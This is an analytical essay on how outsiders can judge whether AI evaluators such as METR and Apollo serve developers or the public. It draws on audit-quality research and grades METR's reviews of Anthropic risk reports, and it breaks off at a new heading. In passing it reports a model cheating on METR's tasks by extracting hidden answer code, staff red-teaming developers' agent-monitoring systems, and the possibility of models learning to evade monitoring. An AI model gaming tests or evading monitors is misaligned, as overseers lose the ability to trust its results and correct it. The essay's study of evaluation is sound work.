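# Observable indicators of whether an AI evaluator serves developers or the public

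## What an outsider has to infer about an evaluator

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or checks the company's claims about their safety. The companies that build the most capable models (the developers) began giving such organisations access around 2023, and outside evaluations now accompany many major releases. But an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to do its work, and could lose it by publishing a report that embarrasses the developer. Someone who sees only the published report therefore has to judge whether the evaluator would have published bad results.

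### The evaluators and their work

Evaluators come in several legal forms. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. It has taken no money from AI companies, though it uses significant free model access from them. Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models scheme against the people who run them, is a firm. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and set up a team to build monitoring products, and it still evaluates the leading developers' models. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in its first year or so, describes automated tests that take a few days, followed by weeks of work with human experts if the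 early results look worrying.

In much of the published work, an evaluator tests a model shortly before its release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with a developer and three, on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, with no company involvement. Evaluators have also begun to review risk reports, in which a developer argues for its view of how dangerous its own models are. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. Some evaluators now work inside the companies. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later in 2026, one employee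 each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. The employees found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

The developer usually decides who gets access, when, and how much. It may also pay the evaluator. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all outside assessors payment that never depends on their results, and some decline it. OpenAI also reviews and approves what these assessors publish.

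### Serving the public, defined by behaviour

The American accounting profession's code, quoted in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, has long required members to serve the public interest and not to subordinate their judgment to others. The duty is clear enough, but an outsider cannot see whether an accountant has subordinated their judgment. A definition that an outsider could in principle check therefore has to refer to conduct.

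An evaluator serves the public if its decision to report a finding does not depend on whether reporting it will harm its relationship with the developer. It serves the developer if it omits or softens important findings when they threaten that relationship. Under this definition, harshness alone is not evidence of serving the public, since an evaluator that finds a model safe and reports so is doing its job. An outsider also learns little from bad news that the developer was happy to see published, and more from findings whose publication harmed the relationship.

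The definition also excludes motives, which some evaluators might think unfair. An evaluator could keep quiet about one problem because it sincerely believes that continued access will let it catch a worse one next year. It may even be right, but it has still withheld a finding from the public because the developer would have minded.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR writes that its need for good working relationships affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgment calls, such as how hard to push back when a company wanted material removed. It also left out some unflattering claims because it judged them neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Dropping weak claims is ordinary scientific caution, but an evaluator that holds unflattering claims to a stricter standard of proof than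 flattering ones is protecting the developer. A reader who never sees the dropped claims cannot tell which happened. METR stands by its conclusions, and its unusually frank disclosure counts in its favour.

### Discovering a problem and reporting it

Accounting researchers faced this difficulty decades ago. Many of them still use a definition of audit quality from a 1981 paper by the economist Linda DeAngelo, which Simunic and Stein (1986) quote in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. She defines it as the joint probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and report it. If an auditor discovers 80% of breaches and reports half of those, its audit quality is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Discovery depends mostly on skill, effort and access to the books, while reporting depends on how much the auditor stands to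 lose by displeasing the client.

DeAngelo's probability applies where a breach exists. An outsider looking at an AI evaluator's record doesn't know that either, so a further factor comes in. Take an engagement to be one agreed piece of evaluation work on one model, report or company, and an adverse finding to be a published conclusion that a model, safeguard or safety claim falls short in a way that matters to the decision at hand. The problem rate is the share of engagements in which there is a real problem to find. The detection rate is the share of those problems that the evaluator discovers, and the reporting rate is the share of discovered problems that it publishes. Then, if each engagement holds at most one problem and the evaluator raises no false alarms:

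adverse-finding rate = problem rate × detection rate × reporting rate

Only the reporting rate measures an evaluator's loyalty, but the public record contains, at best, the number on the left. Two hypothetical evaluators show how much that number can leave out.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Detection rate | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Reporting rate | 0.5 | 1.0 |
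| **Adverse-finding rate** | **0.15** | **0.15** |
| In 100 engagements: problems present | 50 | 20 |
| Problems discovered | 30 | 15 |
| Problems published | 15 | 15 |
| Problems discovered and withheld | 15 | 0 |
| Problems never discovered | 20 | 5 |

Both evaluators publish adverse findings in 15% of their engagements, but A suppresses half of what it finds and B suppresses nothing. The difference matters most to someone reading a clean report. Each evaluator issues 85 clean reports per 100 engagements. A missed or withheld a problem in 35 of its 85, so a clean report from A is wrong about 41% of the time. B missed a problem in 5 of its 85, or about 6%.

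That calculation assumes A writes a clean report whenever it withholds a problem. If A instead publishes nothing about those fifteen engagements, its public record shrinks to 85 reports, 15 of them with adverse findings, a rate of nearly 18%. A would then look slightly tougher than B because it had left its worst results unpublished.

The reporting rate equals the adverse-finding rate divided by the product of the formula's other two factors. Neither factor can exceed 1, so an observed adverse-finding rate of 15% proves only that the evaluator reports at least 15% of the problems it finds. A more precise estimate requires outside information about how common problems are and how good the evaluator is at finding them.

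Economists who study corporate fraud have the same problem, because outsiders see only the fraud that somebody caught. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated the share that normally comes to light by using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. Andersen's former clients then came under closer scrutiny from new auditors, journalists and short sellers. If fraud had previously been as common at these companies as at others, which earlier studies support, then comparing how much old fraud surfaced in the two groups shows how much ordinary scrutiny misses. The researchers estimated that about a third of frauds are normally caught, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The true share is probably lower, since the extra scrutiny may not have exposed everything.

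AI evaluation has not had a comparable shock, such as a sudden re-examination of every model that one evaluator had passed. Even with one, an outsider could not fully measure loyalty using the method of Dyck and colleagues, because "caught" does not separate finding a problem from disclosing it. The method can show that a problem stayed hidden, but not whether the evaluator knew about it.

### Disloyalty, incompetence and lack of access

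If an evaluator reports nothing wrong with a model that later proves dangerous, the evaluator may have known about the danger and not reported it, its tests may have been too weak to detect the danger, or the developer may never have given it the access it needed. The published report could be identical in all three cases.

Even a capable evaluator's tests have considerable limits. In June 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR tries to measure the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. This model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 if it discarded those attempts, and more than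 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR could have missed a jump in ability here even if it was loyal to the public.

An evaluator's access also limits what it can find. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing a finished model could not have caught the recent incident involving an OpenAI agent and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It said evaluators would need the access that employees have. Evaluators would gain work and standing from this argument, but METR gives a concrete reason to believe it: testing before release cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade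 the developer's monitoring, since that takes deep access to internal systems. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". It also counts as third-party assessment some work in which outside experts only add capacity to a developer's own testing, though such work is hardly designed to produce adverse findings.

So the detection rate is itself the product of two shares: the share of problems that an evaluator's access allows it to see, and the share of those that its methods catch. Evaluator A's 0.6 could come from excellent testers who can see only 60% of the problems, or from mediocre testers with full access. More access would help the excellent testers but do little for the mediocre ones.

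An evaluator's loyalty can affect what it finds as well as what it reports. An evaluator anxious to keep a client can accept a narrow brief, or stop investigating when the results start to look awkward. It then has nothing to suppress, so its reporting rate is 100%. The formula counts this as poor detection, although the cause is the same wish to please. An outsider might distinguish it from ordinary poor detection by checking whether the evaluator asked for more access and told the public when the developer refused.

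### Output and input indicators

Outsiders cannot observe the reporting rate, so they have to look for indicators, which are things they can observe and count that give indirect evidence of it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2018), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, follow the usual division in accounting research between output-based and input-based measures. Output measures concern the audit's outcome, such as an auditor's warning that a company may not survive the year, or a later correction of the accounts. Input measures concern the auditor, chiefly its size and fees.

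An AI evaluator's outputs are its published adverse findings, open disagreements with the developer and corrections of its own earlier work. Its inputs are money, access and personal or commercial ties. Outputs are closer to the behaviour in question, but each depends on the three-factor product, so a low count may result from safe models or insensitive tests as easily as from a timid evaluator. Inputs avoid that problem. Apollo's investors, for example, are on record whether or not any model it tests is dangerous. But inputs show only how much temptation an evaluator faces, and evaluators sometimes resist it.

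Inputs can also be ambiguous. Rajgopal and colleagues note that a high audit fee may reflect extra work on a risky client or an auditor too comfortable to object. Access to AI models is ambiguous in the same way. An evaluator working inside a company can discover far more than one testing a finished model from outside, but it also has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement.

### Why reputation may not be enough

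One reasonable argument is that none of this matters much, because an evaluator caught hiding problems would lose its business. DeAngelo made this argument about auditors. As Simunic and Stein explain it, auditors bid low to win a client and recover the loss through later fees, once they know the business and can work more cheaply. Because the auditor wants those later fees, the client has leverage over it. But an auditor with many clients risks losing the fees from all the others if it cheats for one. DeAngelo called those fees a "collateral bond". On this view, large auditors should be more independent than small ones. Simunic and Stein were not wholly convinced, partly because nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall as they get to know a client.

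METR takes no fees, so it would be risking access rather than income, but the same logic applies. An evaluator gains by keeping quiet when one developer's goodwill is worth more to it than the loss from exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. If that chance is 2%, reputation alone keeps an evaluator honest only when the loss is more than fifty times the gain. There are only a handful of leading developers, so access to the others is unlikely to be worth fifty times one developer's goodwill, though the evaluator would also risk losing donors and staff.

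Most withheld findings probably have a low chance of exposure. Somebody has to leak the finding, or the problem has to cause harm that people can trace back to it, and serious failures of that kind are rare. If each of evaluator A's fifteen withheld findings from a hundred engagements has an independent 2% chance of coming out, there is about a 74% chance that none does, in which case A's reputation is as good as B's. Over twelve engagements, the number of METR's partnership reports since 2023, an evaluator that withheld findings at A's rate would withhold about two, with a 96% chance that neither comes out. Employees who resign and talk could raise the odds of exposure considerably. Even then, an evaluator whose clean report turns out to be wrong can reply that its tests were too weak or its access too shallow, and outsiders will often be unable to disprove this.

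## What accounting research found about measuring audit quality

Over decades, accounting researchers have developed indicators of good auditing, which they call audit-quality proxies. They have checked many of these proxies against audits that a regulator or lawyer had examined directly, and some of the most popular ones did badly.

*A review of archival auditing research* (DeFond and Zhang, 2014) found that researchers were using many proxies for audit quality, with little guidance on how to choose among them. It defines higher audit quality as "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", meaning more confidence that the accounts reflect the company's real condition. But published accounts are the joint work of the company and its auditor, so an honest company with good bookkeepers will publish accurate accounts even if its auditor does almost nothing. The unknown problem rate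 in AI evaluation creates the same difficulty.

### The proxies and the reasoning behind them

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's published warning of substantial doubt that a company will survive the coming year. Companies press auditors not to issue these warnings because they can scare off the people a struggling business depends on. Researchers have therefore treated an auditor's willingness to issue them as a sign of independence.

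A restatement is a company's correction of accounts that an auditor had approved. It suggests a poor audit, because the auditor approved figures that turned out to be wrong.

Discretionary accruals take more explaining. A company's profit differs from the cash it took in, because profit includes accruals, such as a sale booked in December that the customer will pay for in February. Managers have some freedom in deciding these amounts and can use it to flatter the results. Researchers estimate the accruals a company would normally have and treat the rest as the managers' doing. An early draft of a study by Daniel Aobdia, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, uses a standard version of the model:

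TA/A = b₁(1/A) + b₂(ΔS/A) + b₃(PPE/A) + b₄ROA + e

TA is total accruals (profit minus operating cash flow), A is the company's assets at the start of the year, ΔS is the change in sales, PPE is property, plant and equipment, and ROA is the previous year's return on assets. Researchers fit the coefficients separately for each industry and year. The leftover, e, is the discretionary part. For example, a company that starts the year with $100 million of assets and reports a profit of $12 million on operating cash flow of $5 million has accruals of 7% of assets. If the model predicts 4%, the company's discretionary accruals are 3% of assets, and a researcher would suspect that the auditor let managers overstate profit. But the leftover also includes anything else the model fails to explain, such as the effect of an unusual contract, and the model does not explain much.

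A simpler proxy is whether a company reports a very small profit, on the theory that some companies that do were really making a loss. In a 2005 survey of 401 chief financial officers, cited in Aobdia's draft, 40% said that to reach an earnings target they would book revenue a quarter early if they could justify either quarter, and 28% said they would draw on reserves set aside earlier.

The remaining proxies describe the auditor. Researchers expect large firms to do better audits, partly because DeAngelo argued that they are more independent and partly because they have better training and technology. Fees can indicate how much work the auditor did. Researchers also look at audit fees as a share of everything the client pays the auditor, since an auditor that earns a lot from consulting for a client has more to lose by upsetting it.

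DeFond and Zhang compare proxies for audit quality by how directly they reflect the auditor's work, how serious a failure they can detect and how much error they contain. The table does the same, using details from Aobdia's draft and from Rajgopal and colleagues.

| Proxy | Usual reading | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going-concern opinion | Willingness to warn suggests independence | It is the auditor's own public statement | It concerns only companies in distress |
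| Restatement | Suggests a poor audit | It shows directly that the auditor approved wrong figures | It is rare, and somebody has to discover the error |
| Discretionary accruals | Large values suggest a lenient auditor | They vary by degree and can register mild manipulation | They are noisy and sometimes biased |
| Auditor size | Larger suggests better | It is easy to observe | It is the same for all of a firm's clients |
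| Fees | A high audit share suggests independence | They vary from client to client | They can reflect effort, risk or dependence |

### Going-concern opinions as a test of independence

Going-concern opinions look like the closest match to an AI evaluator's adverse findings, because in both cases the evaluator publishes something its client would rather it didn't. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, tested whether auditors who earned more from non-audit services were less likely to issue going-concern opinions. They found no significant association with non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. They explained that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighs whatever an auditor would gain by giving in to the client.

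Later evidence is less reassuring. Biswas, Griffin and Lont, in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, found that higher non-audit fees reduced going-concern opinions in the United States around 2002, when Congress tightened the rules on auditors. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found the same association in Australia. Lim and Tan (2008), in *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, point out that studies may have found no effect because their proxies were too weak to detect one. A study that found no difference between AI evaluators who take developers' money and those who don't could have missed a real difference for the same reason.

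Researchers also check how often the warnings come true. They count a type I error when an auditor warns about a company that then survives, and a type II error when a company fails without a warning. Geiger, Gold and Wallage (2021), in *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty*, keep these names but object that neither is really an error, because auditing standards have never asked auditors to predict the future. An auditor can have good grounds for doubt about a company that survives. Both outcomes can still hurt the auditor, since a failure without a warning brings lawsuits and a loss of reputation, and a company that survives a warning is more likely to change auditors.

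American auditors issue so many going-concern warnings that most are bound to look mistaken. According to the *2023 Going Concerns Report* (2023), 24.3% of companies received one in fiscal 2022. Suppose auditors warn 243 of 1,000 companies and 50 of the 1,000 fail within the year (a hypothetical figure, and probably too high). Even if the auditors warned all 50, 79% of the warned companies would survive. If they warned only 30 of the 50, 88% would survive and 40% of the failures would come without warning. An auditor can reduce unannounced failures by warning more companies, but more of the warned companies will then survive. An auditor who is reluctant to warn will miss more failures, but may look accurate if a researcher counts only the false alarms.

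The raw number of warnings also depends heavily on the economy. The share of companies receiving one peaked at 28.3% in fiscal 2008, during the financial crisis, probably because more companies were in trouble rather than because auditors were more willing to warn. The number of warnings hit a record low in fiscal 2020, the first year of the pandemic, perhaps because emergency aid kept weak companies going. Any comparison of two auditors therefore has to account for how troubled their clients were.

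### Checking the proxies against lawsuits and enforcement

To test the proxies, researchers need some audits they know were bad. Rajgopal and colleagues drew these audits from 141 enforcement releases by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and 153 investor lawsuits against auditors that courts had not dismissed. They read each one and sorted the complaints into 45 kinds of alleged deficiency.

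They then tested 14 proxies against the six most common allegations. The accused audits covered 344 company-years (one company's accounts for one year), 300 of them from the lawsuits. They compared these with 3,935 company-years in which regulators or investors had pursued the company's managers but not its auditor. Those companies had probably published bad accounts too, so the test was whether a proxy could indicate a bad audit and not only bad accounts. With all the proxies in the same model, restatements predicted every allegation, while auditor size predicted only half of them.

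| Allegation against the auditor | Cases | More likely after a restatement | Less likely with a large auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of professional care | 177 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong audit opinion | 156 | Yes | No |
| Poor planning and supervision | 126 | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of independence | 122 | Yes | No |
| Poor understanding of the client's internal controls | 106 | Yes | No |

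The independence row is the most relevant to an evaluator's loyalty. Rajgopal and colleagues found that large auditors were less likely to face complaints about effort and planning but no less likely to face complaints about independence, even though they are supposed to be more independent. The researchers also reported no link between going-concern opinions and independence allegations. For studies of independence, they recommend using restatements and the audit share of fees. In their single-proxy model, a restatement was associated with roughly double the odds of an independence allegation. A higher audit share was associated with lower odds, but adding it hardly improved the model's predictions.

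Audit fees as a share of total fees predicted five of the six allegations, and so did having an auditor that led the local market in the client's industry. Discretionary accruals, the most elaborate proxy, predicted none. Total accruals, which can be calculated without a model of what is normal, predicted all six when tested alone but only one when the other proxies were included.

Together the proxies were fairly informative. Given one audit accused of neglecting internal controls and one from the comparison group, a model using only basic facts about the companies would rank the accused audit as riskier 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the proxies raised this to about 80%.

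These allegations are not proof, however, because nearly all the cases were settled before a court decided whether the auditors had done what the complaints described. Some of the link between restatements and allegations could also come from how lawyers choose whom to sue, which would make restatements look like a better measure of audit quality than they are. A lawyer deciding whether to sue the auditor as well as the managers will surely notice that the company has withdrawn accounts the auditor approved.

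### Checking the proxies against inspections

The United States also has a regulator that inspects audits directly, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it in 2002, after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Before that, accounting firms reviewed one another. The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they regularly audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. It chooses some of each firm's completed audits, favouring those it considers risky, and sends experienced former auditors to spend about a week on each. They read the working papers, question the team and decide whether the work was sufficient to support the opinion. If it wasn't, the PCAOB publishes the deficiency without naming the company. It also criticises firms' general quality controls, and makes some of these criticisms public when a firm has not fixed the problem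 within 12 months (PCAOB, 2026).

Aobdia had access to the confidential data, including the companies' names. His draft covers 3,997 inspected audits from fiscal 2003 to 2012, of which 27% had a deficiency. An audit was 11 percentage points more likely to have a deficiency if the company later restated its financial statements, and nearly 7 points more likely if the company reported a very small profit. The likelihood rose by only about 2 points when discretionary accruals were one standard deviation higher.

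Auditors had issued going-concern opinions in 9% of the deficient audits but only 5% of the others. Where the company did not go on to declare bankruptcy, the probability of a deficiency was about 16 percentage points higher if the auditor had issued such a warning. Aobdia suggests that the warning works as a disclaimer, making a successful lawsuit less likely and so giving the auditor less reason to be thorough. He also mentions that distressed companies may keep poor records, which would make them harder to audit. Both explanations are plausible, and either would be a reason not to treat frequent warnings as a mark of quality.

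Adding the proxies to basic facts about the companies barely improved the predictions, raising the probability of ranking a deficient audit above a sound one from 58.6% to 61.3%. With the proxies alone, it was 57.6%. Aobdia rescaled these figures so that guessing scores zero and perfect prediction scores 100%, and concluded that public measures explain only 6% to 15% of the deficiencies. Some of the weakness could come from the inspections, because inspectors look at selected parts of an audit and record whether it passed or failed, but not how close the result was.

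The published version, *Do practitioner assessments agree with academic proxies for audit quality?* (Aobdia, 2019), is milder. It compares fifteen proxies with both PCAOB inspections and accounting firms' internal inspections. Aobdia reported that restatements, very small profits and audit fees were significantly associated with both. Seven other proxies were associated with one of the two, and five with neither. He concluded that academics and practitioners agree to some extent on which audits are bad.

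The internal inspections are a weaker standard to check against. Aobdia and Petacchi found in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* that audit teams can often predict these inspections and concentrate their effort on the audits the firm will inspect. The extra effort makes a good rating more likely. PCAOB inspections seem harder to predict, since partners at large firms said in a survey that they could not tell which of their audits the regulator would choose.

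### Why the two checks can disagree

Lawsuits usually follow a bad outcome, while inspectors judge the work. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, describe an auditor who does almost nothing and approves a company's accounts, which happen to be accurate. An inspector would fail that audit, but there would be no restatement and nobody would have a reason to sue. Conversely, a careful auditor can miss a clever fraud and be sued when it comes to light, yet still satisfy an inspector.

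This difference may explain the odd results for going-concern opinions. Rajgopal and colleagues found going-concern warnings in only about 3% of the company-years in which auditors faced accusations, against 5% in the comparison group. In Aobdia's data, the bad audits had more warnings than the good ones. If warnings protect auditors from lawsuits, as earlier research suggests, bad audits with a warning would appear in the inspection files but seldom in court.

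The studies also disagree about small profits, which were associated with more deficiencies in Aobdia's data but fewer allegations in Rajgopal and colleagues' study. The definitions of small profits differ. Aobdia counted companies with a return on assets between 0% and 3%, while Rajgopal and colleagues describe their measure as anything below 3%, which would include companies making a loss. Auditors may also take more care with struggling clients because they expect trouble.

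Doxey and colleagues think outcomes should be given more weight. The head of the PCAOB had called a deficiency rate of 46% "unacceptably high", yet serious restatements have been relatively rare since 2007. Their rate is below the 5% of materially wrong accounts that a common rule of thumb allows. Doxey and colleagues estimate that the market value lost when companies disclose these restatements is about 0.025% of the market's average annual value. They also interviewed 20 members of audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's auditor, and 19 said audit quality was strong.

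Those committee members help choose the auditors, so they are hardly neutral. A low restatement rate is also reassuring only if most errors eventually come to light, and Dyck and colleagues' estimate that about a third of corporate frauds are normally caught gives some reason to doubt that. But Doxey and colleagues are right that a deficiency in the audit work does not mean the accounts were wrong, a point the PCAOB also makes in its inspection reports. Similarly, an AI evaluator's tests can be too weak to support its conclusion without the conclusion being false. An outsider who waits for a disaster will learn only about the false conclusions.

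### Inspection results and the abandoned metrics rule

The inspector's figures also have problems. Deficiency rates have fallen quickly. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reported problems in 39% of audits inspected in 2024, down from nearly half the year before. According to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, the rate at PwC, one of the four largest firms, fell from 18% in 2023 to 16% in 2024 and 9% in 2025. The PCAOB (2026) listed three of 64 Deloitte audits in its overview of deficiencies for 2025.

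At a single firm such a change could easily be luck, since PwC's latest improvement was from ten deficient audits to six, out of 64 each year. But the largest firms improved together. They may have done better work in response to years of criticism, and the inspections may also have become less strict. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* noted that both the board and the inspection program had mostly been rebuilt, and Ellis (2026) reported that the regulator had lost its leadership and part of its budget within a year. Worldwide, however, inspection findings rose slightly in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Less strict inspections can't be the whole explanation, because the American rate was already falling in 2024. Still, an inspector's finding rate depends on the same three factors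 as an evaluator's.

Investors have little information about audit quality between inspections. In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule that would have required accounting firms to publish standard measures of how they work. The measures covered partner and manager involvement, workload, training hours and staff retention, according to PrimeGlobal's *Regulatory rollbacks in US auditing*. A companion rule required more information about firms' fees, finances and governance. Investor advocates had wanted such figures for years to help shareholders decide whether to approve a company's auditor. The accountants' professional body objected that the requirements would have "harmed the U.S. capital markets and the investing public", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules requiring extensive firm and engagement metrics*.

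The rules needed the SEC's approval and never took effect. The SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025) records that the PCAOB submitted them on 22 November 2024 and withdrew them on 11 February 2025, before the SEC had decided. The PCAOB indicated that it would do more work on them, but Thomson Reuters' *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules* reported that it was unclear whether a revised version would appear within four years. Nobody knows whether the new measures would have predicted bad audits. None of the 14 proxies that Rajgopal and colleagues tested covers workload, training or staff retention, so publishing the measures would have let researchers test them.

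### What AI evaluation lacks

Even these modest results depended on conditions that AI evaluation lacks. American public companies must publish audited accounts every year, so investors would notice a missing audit opinion. AI evaluations usually depend on the developer's consent, so if no report appears, an outsider often can't tell whether an evaluator found something unwelcome or never tested the model.

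Auditors also write their opinions in a standard form, so researchers can sort thousands of them by computer according to whether they contain a going-concern warning. Two careful readers of an AI evaluator's report may disagree about whether it contains an adverse finding, because AI evaluators choose their own tests and wording.

The small number of engagements is a harder obstacle. In Aobdia's data, the average deficiency rate was 27%, and a restatement was associated with a rate 11 percentage points higher. A researcher would need about 280 engagements in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the 5% significance level. METR lists fifteen of its own model evaluation reports over three and a half years.

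Company failures also leave public records. A bankruptcy has a date and a court file, and a restatement identifies the accounts that were wrong. But a dangerous ability that an AI evaluator missed may never become public. If it does, the developer may have already changed the model or its safeguards, so that nobody can repeat the original test.

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the PCAOB either, whose inspectors can read an auditor's working papers whether or not anything has gone wrong. Someone with the same access to an AI evaluator's files could measure its reporting rate directly by comparing the problems it found with those it published.

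## How often an evaluator reports adverse findings

An outsider can, without access to an evaluator's files, count how often its published verdicts go against the developer. This adverse-finding rate is the counterpart of the going-concern rate in auditing. Whoever calculates it has to decide which reports to count and what each one concludes, and those decisions can change the rate considerably even if the evaluator's behaviour stays the same.

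### Choosing the denominator

Outsiders can only calculate adverse findings as a share of the engagements an evaluator has published, because they seldom hear about the others. Even listing the published ones takes some work. In November 2026, METR's page of updates omitted an evaluation that METR had published in June.

One engagement can produce several documents. In November 2026, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The review evaluates Anthropic's argument about AI taking over AI research, and the assessment gives METR's own conclusions about how much AI is speeding up the company's work. Both came from the same period of access to Anthropic, so they should count as one engagement.

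METR also published two versions of some reviews. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as first received. It then reviewed a revised version and reached the same overall verdict (METR, 2026). In May, METR did this again with the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and kept its verdict in the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR recommends that readers use the original reviews. The originals are also better for counting adverse findings, because by the second version the developer has had a chance to fix what the evaluator criticised.

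METR's Frontier Risk Report poses the opposite problem because it covers four companies in one document. It should count as four engagements only if a reader can find a separate verdict on each company. Otherwise the total would count a single judgment four times.

Reviews of risk reports are the easiest engagements to compare with audits, because the evaluator judges a claim the developer has made.

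### Grading the verdicts

Evaluators nearly always criticise something, so a yes-or-no record of whether a review contains criticism would be useless. Four grades capture most of what matters:

| Grade | The evaluator's published position |
|---|---|
| Agrees | It accepts the developer's conclusion and thinks the evidence is good enough, whatever smaller criticisms it makes |
| Faults the evidence | It accepts the conclusion but thinks the developer's case for it, or for an important part of it, is inadequate |
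| Doubts a threshold | It accepts the overall conclusion but thinks the developer may have crossed a limit that the developer said it had respected |
| Rejects the conclusion | It thinks the risk is higher than the developer concluded, or declines to accept the conclusion |

A review that doubts a threshold gets a more severe grade than one that faults the evidence, because developers attach safety commitments to their thresholds. If a review fits more than one grade, it gets the most severe. The grader should publish the sentence each grade is based on, and a second person should grade the same reviews without seeing the first grader's results.

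An evaluator's own severity labels can help in grading its reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) defines a minor issue as one that is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about some claim without overturning the key conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion. A review that reports a critical issue would therefore usually belong in the "rejects the conclusion" grade.

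### METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of this kind between October 2025 and November 2026, all about Anthropic. Four include a verdict in an executive summary. The grade for the fifth, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based on a one-line summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that METR questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

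| Date and subject of review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's verdict | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk very low | METR agreed and thought the evidence strong enough overall | Agrees |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk very low but not negligible | METR agreed but found several supporting claims weak | Faults the evidence |
| May 2026: automated research, February risk report | Risk very low | METR agreed but thought Anthropic's evidence inadequate | Faults the evidence |
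| October 2026: misalignment, August risk report | Risk low | Jurkovic and colleagues agreed but questioned the methodology | Faults the evidence (provisional) |
| November 2026: automated research, August risk report | Risk low | METR agreed but thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold | Doubts a threshold |

METR did not reject Anthropic's bottom line in any of the five.

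Some of these grades are close calls. In the October 2025 review, METR judged 16 of Anthropic's claims separately, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with two. It also gave 31 ratings for the reasoning and information behind these claims, of which six were for a significant problem and none for a critical one. Two of the six concerned Anthropic's main conclusion, so a strict grader might put the review under "faults the evidence". But METR wrote that the evidence for the most important parts was rigorous enough to support the conclusion. In March, by contrast, it wrote that several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

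The May verdict came closest to a rejection. METR would likely have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone, but evidence that appeared after the model's release changed its mind. Similarly, in March METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It makes sense for an evaluator to use this later evidence, but somebody deciding whether to release the model would not have had it. If the grade depended only on the developer's own case at the time, the May review would probably count as a rejection, making one rejection in five reviews.

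METR's rate of adverse findings therefore depends on what counts as adverse. It is 0% if only rejections count, 20% if doubts about a threshold also count, and 80% if faulting the evidence is enough. Under the earlier definition, an adverse finding has to matter to the decision at hand. The November review meets that test and the May review arguably does, so the rate is 40% if both count. Publishing all the grades is better than choosing one of these figures, because readers can then apply their own cut-off.

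Mixing types of engagement would change the rate again. People whose job is to attack a system usually find something, as METR's employees did at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Adding those two exercises to the five reviews would more than double the share with a doubted threshold or something equally serious, from one in five to three in seven (43%), even though METR's behaviour had not changed.

### Evaluations with no claim to judge

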